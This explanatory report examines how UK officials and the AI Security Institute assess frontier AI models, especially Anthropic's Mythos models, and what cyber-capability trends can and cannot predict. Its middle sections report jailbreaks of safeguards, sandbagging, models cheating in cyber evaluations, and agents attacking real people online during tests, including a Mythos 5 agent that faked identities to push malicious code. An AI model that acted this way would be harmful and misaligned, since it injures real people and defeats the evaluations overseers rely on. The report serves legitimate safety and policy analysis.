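# How UK national security officials assess frontier AI models they cannot test

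## Who assesses frontier AI models for the UK government, and what testing tells them

On 1 September 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, an AI model with relaxed safeguards, offered only to approved partners. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests such models for the UK government, had not examined it, but British officials still had to assess the risk. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations.

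A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It can write software, answer research questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer. The same skills can help someone break into a network or make a weapon, so developers add safeguards: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous output, and monitoring. The UK government assesses new models mainly through pre-deployment testing, in which its AI Security Institute (AISI) asks the developer for early access and runs its own tests. If AISI gets no access, officials must treat the model as untested, even though others may have examined it.

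### Anthropic's model names

Mythos 5.1 belongs to a family of models whose names are easy to confuse.

- **April 2026:** Claude Mythos Preview, open only to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of about 200 organisations that Anthropic had approved.
- **June 2026:** Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, launched on the same day.
- **1 September 2026:** Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1.

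Mythos and Fable models with the same number are the same model with different safeguards. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* explains that Fable 5 had the capabilities of the Mythos models, plus protections against cyber misuse that made it fit for public release. Findings about one model's capabilities should therefore apply to its counterpart, but findings about its safeguards do not.

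Press reports sometimes mix up the models' names. ITPro, for instance, dates the launch of Mythos 5 to April, but the April model was Mythos Preview. Ministers added to the confusion by calling that model just "Mythos" in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

### Who does what

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the UK government, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Kyle (2025), writing to the Commons science committee as science secretary, said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech were outside its remit. He also told AISI to test models wherever they came from, including open ones that anyone can download. Beaumont (2025), AISI's director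 at the time, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that its staff had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises on cyber defence. Kyle called it the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI. Much of its advice does not depend on examining a particular model. In April 2026, for example, its chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations to raise their security baselines, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports.

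GCHQ and MI5, the domestic security service, assess threats, which depend on who wants to harm the UK and what they are able to do, as well as on the technology. A test can establish that a model finds flaws in software, but learning whether a hostile state or criminal group is using one to do so takes intelligence work. MI5 announced a dedicated AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC) in October 2026. AISI's results feed into these threat assessments, and Beaumont describes exercises and briefings with national security partners to help them plan for new capabilities.

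Ministers decide what to do. They can warn businesses, pay for better defences, and negotiate with the companies or with Washington, but they cannot block a release. "We cannot stop those models," the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs on 8 July 2026 (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). When ministers sent the April letter to businesses, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they relied on AISI's finding that the model was substantially better at cyber offence than earlier ones.

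AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's functions among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, AISI and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government drives the overall strategy. Jade Leung is both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Narayan now attends Cabinet, and his post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department.

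### Access depends on the developer's consent

AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. Some of these agreements are part of wider memoranda of understanding between the government and companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Beaumont notes that all of the memoranda contain a commitment to work with AISI. Such a memorandum normally records an intention, and does not give AISI a legally enforceable right.

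In July 2025 an MP asked the science secretary whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, replied on 18 July that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" and that existing expert regulators were best placed to do it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). She announced no powers and did not mention AISI.

Regulation at the point of use applies rules where someone uses an AI system. For example, a financial regulator supervises how a bank uses a model to assess loans. This leaves a gap for frontier models, because a regulator gets involved only when a model is used in its sector, while national security officials need to assess the model earlier, when it is still with a developer abroad. In October 2025, a peer asked Baroness Lloyd of Effra about binding regulatory functions for AISI. She accepted that the most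 advanced systems pose distinct risks but made no commitment.

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system at the July 2026 hearing. He argued that the outcome was what mattered, and that the UK was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said the UK had obtained this access by building an institute that companies found worth working with, and that to his knowledge no country outside the US had obtained it by statute. He thought any change to how the UK gets access should be judged against that record, but he did not rule out legislation later.

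The record was good when he spoke, but less than eight weeks later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to AISI. The institute's current director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic said no organisation outside the US had the model. If access depended on being in the US, AISI's technical skill could not have secured it. In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he cautioned that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

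Even when AISI has access to a model, that access may be limited. At the same July hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim ones from a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee further detail. The two positions are closer than they sound, since AISI can evaluate a model in a short test, but officials reading the results need to know whether the test was short.

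Developers don't have to delay a release when testing finds problems. In a Lords exchange in June 2026, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. Complaints like this prompted the proposals for a legal power.

### How a pre-deployment test works

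A test begins when the developer gives staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to the model before release. They need a version with fewer safeguards than customers will get, because a model that refuses to write an attack program scores the same as one that does not know how. AISI therefore works under what its *Incident Report* of August 2026 calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In cyber tests in July 2026, its staff switched off the developers' classifiers, which are separate programs that check for signs of misuse. Only the developer can provide such a version, at least for a closed model.

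The staff then give the model sets of tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes the methods. Some tasks are questions that a computer can mark, including more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. As a human baseline, specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set.

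Other tasks are longer. The model may have to write a laboratory protocol, which AI graders score from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one component the experiment needs to succeed. AISI checked some of these protocols in a laboratory. It tests cyber skills on "ranges", which are networks of computers built to resemble a target. In one range, the model has to find nine hidden strings of text, each of which takes a sequence of successful moves to reach. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model.

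Some studies test how well people perform with a model's help, rather than testing the model alone. In one, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with the models. This is closer to what a security official wants to know than a model's exam score is, although people who can write a feasible protocol may still fail to carry it out.

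Testers then try to get a model to show the most it can do, a process called elicitation. A model's score depends partly on the software around it, which determines the tools it can call, the instructions it receives and how much computing it can use. Researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving this setup for one leading model and, without changing the model, raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing that an unoptimised one needed. A test result is therefore closer to the minimum a model can do than the maximum, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

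After testing a model, AISI tells the developer about weaknesses and possible fixes. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the findings lead to "tangible changes" to models before deployment, though he gave no examples (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI also shares what it has learned with the national security agencies and the NCSC so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Some results appear in the developer's system card, the document in which a company reports its own tests at release. AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse.

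### What officials cannot learn without the model

Testers try to answer three separate questions about a model: what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything harmful. Losing access to the model weakens some of these answers more than others.

Officials who cannot test a model can still judge its capability partly from the developer's own scores and from how fast earlier models improved. But they have no result on AISI's private tasks, which would let them compare the new model directly with those AISI has already tested. They also cannot find out how much more the model could do with better tools or a larger budget. The developer may have explored this thoroughly or hardly at all, and a published score does not show which unless the company explains its method.

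Safeguards are harder to judge from outside, because officials cannot infer their strength from anything else they can observe. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Resistance depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into its defences. AISI's experts look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, and they had found one in every system they had tested. Breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes with a method that was already public, while breaking those of another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method.

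A model can also be well defended against questions about biology and poorly defended against everything else. Officials who know only that a company's previous model held up well have weak grounds for assuming the next one will. Once a model is on public sale, outsiders can at least test the version that customers use, but they cannot do this with a model that, like Mythos 5.1, goes only to approved partners.

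Testing for unprompted behaviour requires the deepest access to a model. One worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. AISI has tried to detect it by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and by using probes trained to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The probes worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger one doing a more complex task. Both methods require access to the model, and ordinary customer access is not enough to use the probes.

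AISI's own tests in July 2026 show how easily such behaviour could escape notice. Its staff ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent (a model acting by itself through software tools) took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, so someone who ran the challenge only a handful of times might well have seen nothing unusual. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code.

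To find out why it had happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran further experiments. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often treated the targets as part of the simulation, for unsound reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model about its intentions therefore cannot replace observing its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so officials have reason to suspect the same fault in a model they have not seen. They could learn how often it would occur only by running that model many times.

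## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: what the test found and what the trend had predicted

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It had been measuring the cyber skills of earlier models since 2023. This makes it possible to compare the test results with what officials would have expected from past progress if they had not had access to the model.

### What the test found

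AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI grades these tasks from beginner to expert level, and no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time. AISI limited the computing used in each attempt by allowing up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

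Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens of steps. To test whether models can do this, AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

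Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI did not learn how well the model could attack the industrial equipment.

AISI cautioned that its staff had told the model to attack and had given it network access. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked the defensive tools that many real companies use, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

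AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With only ten attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and about 26% to 88% for 6. These ranges overlap, so the scores on The Last Ones alone do not prove that the newer version was better, although the first completion of Cooling Tower also suggests that it was.

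Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the stronger version of Mythos Preview, as the research organisation Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's first published results came from the earlier version, so the government's first assessment described a weaker model than the one companies were already using, even though AISI had early access.

Observers disagreed about how big an advance the model was. pointestimate argued in *How good is Mythos?* that the first complete attack did not imply a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already come very close to finishing. This is a fair warning about "first model to" claims, since a small improvement can be enough for a model to finish an attack. The average number of steps completed is a better guide than the number of completed attacks, and it rose from 16 to 22.

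### The letter to businesses

The result reached businesses within days, in the open letter that the science secretary at the time, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent on 15 April. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, asked business leaders to do three things:

- discuss cyber risk at the next board meeting and regularly after that;
- obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as software updates and access controls;
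- follow the NCSC's advice and join its Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

The ministers acknowledged that the government already recommended these measures against traditional cyber threats. The advice did not depend on how many steps Mythos Preview had completed, and they could have given it without any test. But the test, which a government body had run, gave them a reason to send the advice that week. Without the test, they would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of its product.

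Kendall and Jarvis also told businesses that, by AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. Officials could use a figure like this to judge a model they had not tested.

### How AISI measures the trend

AISI measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. To get these times for its capture-the-flag tasks, AISI timed human cyber experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs models on the tasks and works out the task length at which each model's success rate falls to 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16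 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

The usual way to find the horizon is to fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / h50)^β)

Here L is the length of the task, h50 is the horizon at 50% success, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h50 × 0.25^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so horizons measured at different success rates are not directly comparable.

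The type of curve also affects the answer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses public data from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks. An alternative statistical model predicted the AI models' successes better overall than METR's standard method. The two methods' horizon estimates differed most in the range where the alternative appeared to improve most on METR's.

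To turn horizons into a trend, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/D)

In this formula, h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months ahead, and D is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated D at 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. That was when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

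Other researchers found similar rates. In July 2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) put the doubling time at about 5 months, although Peters called it a rough research note. AISI later estimated 8 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran a study with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks.

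The differences look small, but they compound. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow in one year at each rate.

| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 | 4.3 times |
| Peters, July 2025 | about 5 | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 | 5.9 times |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 4.2 | 7.2 times |
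| Kendall and Jarvis, April 2026 | 4 | 8 times |

If a model has a one-hour horizon, its successor a year later would therefore have a horizon of just under 3 hours when D is 8, just under 6 hours when D is 4.7, and 8 hours when D is 4.

### What the trend would have predicted for Mythos Preview

If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from AISI, officials in April 2026 would have had the February estimate of 4.7 months and the slower November estimate of 8 months. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends, so officials who relied on either would have underestimated Mythos Preview.

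AISI's published figures give a rough estimate of how far the predictions fell short. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, and Mythos Preview followed six to seven months later. Over that period, the horizon would have grown to just under half an hour if it doubled every 8 months, or to about 40 to 45 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. In July 2026 AISI estimated the frontier horizon at roughly 2 hours with the same token limit, nearly three times the higher prediction and more than four times the lower one. The comparison is approximate because AISI produced the two figures in separate analyses and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time.

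Epoch AI made a separate estimate by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If time horizons followed the same pattern, a 7-month lead over a trend that doubles every 4.7 months would mean a horizon 2.8 times as long as predicted. That is close to the rough calculation above, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's tests.

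The true error could be larger, because Mythos Preview reached the limit of what AISI's tasks could measure. The longest task would take a human 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. AISI's upper estimates of the model's horizon are therefore very uncertain.

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. It also said its exponential curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Officials without access to the model would have had no reason to expect a break at that moment, because a trend drawn from earlier models cannot include a research advance that the developer has not yet disclosed. Anthropic did have a reason to expect one. Its system card for Mythos Preview reports an upward bend in the company's own measure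 of capability and attributes it to specific advances by its human researchers, though the size of the bend varied a good deal with the method.

A single trend also combines skills that may improve at different speeds. An attacker has to find a weakness in software and then develop an exploit, a way of using that weakness. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a leap in exploit development, which most of its benchmarks measure. The evidence on finding weaknesses was mixed. Across 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so much of the increase may have come from extra searching. In the heavily audited curl software library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Defenders need to know which skill has improved,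 because better exploit development gives them less time to fix weaknesses that are already public.

### Where the "4 months" in the letter came from

None of AISI's published estimates for its own cyber tasks gives a doubling time of 4 months. The letter's "8 months previously" matches the November 2025 estimate, but the next estimate was 4.7 months, which would normally round to 5.

The closest match is with METR's software tasks, for which AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. Ministers may have used a rounded figure that took this wider evidence into account, rounded 4.7 down, or received an internal estimate that AISI updated after testing Mythos Preview. Kendall and Jarvis did not explain how they arrived at the number.

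The difference between doubling times of 4 and 4.7 months hardly matters for the message to businesses, but it matters more for planning, because growth over a year is 8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. The wording of the letter is a bigger problem, because ministers applied the figure to "frontier model capabilities" in general, whereas AISI had measured the length of a particular set of cyber tasks, at 80% reliability and with a fixed token limit. That measurement does not show that skill in biology, for instance, is doubling at the same rate.

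### Why a test can also underestimate a model

The test is an imperfect standard for judging the trend's prediction, because tests tend to underestimate models. Limits on computing are one reason. When AISI calculates the trend, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Someone using the model to attack a real network would not have to keep to that limit.

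Token budgets have a large effect on results in cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warned that a model with a success rate of 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. The larger runs cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, so even an attacker with little money could afford them. The expense is mainly a problem for testers, who have to repeat many tasks many times.

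AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the time horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

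A low token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a human would need. The model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. If it runs out of tokens on a long task, the tester may record a failure that a higher limit would have prevented.

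The limit also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same were true of the whole period behind the February estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Mythos Preview may therefore have been surprising partly because AISI had measured the trend at a low token limit, although the model also beat the trend when tested at that limit.

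Larger token budgets help less in some fields than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. On capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Going beyond the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on advanced mathematics problems, but only 0.3 on one of the software benchmarks. On health questions, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget.

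METR (2026) concludes from this kind of pattern that a plain score is enough when extra spending makes little difference, but that otherwise the measure has to account for spending. Extra spending clearly makes a large difference in cyber, so an official who reads a cyber score, whether from AISI or from a developer, needs to know the token limit and whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

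Scores can also be too high. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it did not use. Testers can look for this in the record of what the model did, which officials with only a published score do not have.

### Predicting cyber skills from general benchmarks

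Developers usually publish a model's scores on public benchmarks at release. Researchers have tried to use general scores like these to predict how well a model will perform as an agent.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that performance on two sets of agent tasks was highly predictable from simple benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Predicting a future model's performance is harder because its scores on those benchmarks are also unknown until the developer releases the model.

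Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to get round this by starting from the release date. They compared six methods and chose one with two steps. The first uses a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its release date. They measured general ability by Elo rating, a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The second step uses an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a score on a particular benchmark.

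To check the methods, the researchers fitted them to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models in total. The typical error (root mean square error) was 9.5 percentage points for the method they chose, compared with 8.2 for the best method and 19.7 for the worst. But these checks used question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agent tasks, and some tested predictions only two months ahead.

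Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. They expected the best agents to score 55% in January 2026 with simple tools and 66% with better ones. Their best guess was that a model would reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Progress was much faster than that. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 89%, and Opus 4.6 reached 100% in February 2026, according to *Cybench*, a web page by hugobowne that reproduces figures from Anthropic's system card. The forecast for January was therefore at least 23 points too low, more than twice the typical error in the researchers' own checks. Models passed 90% about ten months earlier than the central estimate, and before the 95% interval began. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges with its own setup, so the comparison is not exact,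 but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not allow for models that use more computing power while they work. The results of AISI's low-budget tests are too low for the same reason.

Once a model has been released, a general index can at least narrow the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability and compares it with METR's time horizons. The combined measure accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while one well-known science benchmark accounted for 75%.

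Even a close fit of this kind leaves large errors for individual models, because the horizon is on a logarithmic scale. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists both measures. Opus 4.6 has a general score of 155.0 and a horizon of 719 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a slightly higher general score, 156.5, but a horizon of only 342 minutes. An official with only the general scores would have ranked the two models' horizons in the wrong order and missed a twofold difference.

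By April 2026 some public benchmarks had also become too easy. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both solved every Cybench challenge in every trial, so their scores could not show which was better. Anthropic wrote that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models. On CyberGym, a harder benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Without their own test, officials would have seen from Anthropic's figures that Mythos Preview was better, but they could not have checked this independently.

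### When a trend can stand in for a test

A trend is accurate enough for a decision if no likely error would change that decision. In April 2026 the best available trend was wrong by a factor of about three, or roughly seven months. A business deciding whether to install updates faster can tolerate an error of that size, since the capability is coming either way. So can a department planning its cyber defences for the following year, especially as AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by only 4 to 7 months.

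Planners should treat the trend as a minimum and add a margin, because a plan without one would have failed in April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both ahead of the trend, the Cybench forecast was too low, and small token budgets lower test results further. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview suggests one possible margin, though one surprising model is weak evidence for an exact number. An official preparing for the next model could ask whether defences would cope if it arrived with the abilities the trend predicts for 13 months later.

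The trend becomes less reliable the further ahead officials look. If the doubling time is between 4.1 and 5.0 months, as AISI estimates, the horizon grows by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 in one year and 28 to 58 in two. AISI's range for the doubling time covers only the effect of leaving out one model. It does not include the chance that the rate itself changes, as it did between AISI's November and February estimates.

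Ministers deciding whether to press a company to delay a model's release or restrict access to it need test results from that model, and a trend is a poor substitute. They could not have learned from the trend whether Mythos Preview could complete a network attack from start to finish, or whether the next version would do so twice as often. The trend also provides no evidence about safeguards or unprompted behaviour.

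Estimating the trend also depends on continued testing. AISI's figure of 4.7 months came from running successive models on the same private tasks under the same conditions. If developers withhold their best models, AISI can estimate the trend only from the others, and officials will be slower to notice when progress speeds up.

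## Models the institute first saw at or after release, 2024 to 2026

AISI sometimes first examines a model when the public is already using it. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro after release, although the company had agreed to testing before deployment. The Chinese company DeepSeek offered the UK no early access to R1, which it published for anyone to download in January 2025.

### The promise of early access

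In June 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give UK researchers early access to new models (New Statesman, 2023). At an international AI safety summit hosted by the UK at Bletchley Park that November, nine developers, including Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to work with governments on testing models for the most extreme risks before deployment.

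In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) repeats these claims and adds that, "if true", a lack of access would undermine the institute's mission.

In May the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) also said that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access requested, but it relied on recent press reports, so it does not independently confirm Politico's account. AISI was more positive that month, describing real engagement from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing. Engagement could mean talks as well as access, and the results AISI published in May covered five models that were already public. In a later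 post, written before it changed its name in February 2025, AISI said it had conducted several pre-deployment tests, so it had at least some early access by then.

It is also unclear why the three companies had not given access; they may have refused or still been negotiating terms. The committee asked the government to say which models the institute had tested before deployment, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. It also wanted the government to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons.

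The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's reply on 10 January 2025 as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to *Governance of AI*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, the government told the committee that AISI was working with multiple developers but could not publish many details because they were commercially sensitive.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

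At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outside bodies such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It still had not published one on 9 April, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported the omission. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish them when the model went into full production. But by then Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, as TIME reported in August 2025.

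Google published a model card, its version of a system card, 22 days after release. The eight-page card had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google added a 17-page document with details of its tests. The tests found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but none that Google considered dangerous yet. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

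On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments, in an open letter to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Nolan (2025) reported the accusation the same day in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. PauseAI, the campaign group that published the letter, now lists 63 parliamentary signatories (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, asked Google to set a timetable for future safety reports. They also argued that calling a model experimental did not remove the company's obligations once the public could use the model.

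Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, that its models underwent safety checks "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But it also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. The statement about safety checks was therefore accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that AISI had tested the model before release.

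The disagreement is partly about what counts as deployment. If an experimental release does not count, Google could argue that AISI received the model in time. The parliamentarians' definition, which includes experimental releases, is more useful to security officials because an attacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

Google's record also shows that a company may give early access to one model but not the next. If Politico was right, Google DeepMind was the only one of the four companies giving early access in spring 2024. An official who expected the same in March 2025 would have been wrong, because Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro late. It then provided Gemini 3 before release.

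### The "running commentary" answer

Google gave AISI early access to Gemini 3, which prompted an MP to ask on 2 January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their most recent models. Narayan replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models AISI was testing or could access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament). He added that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

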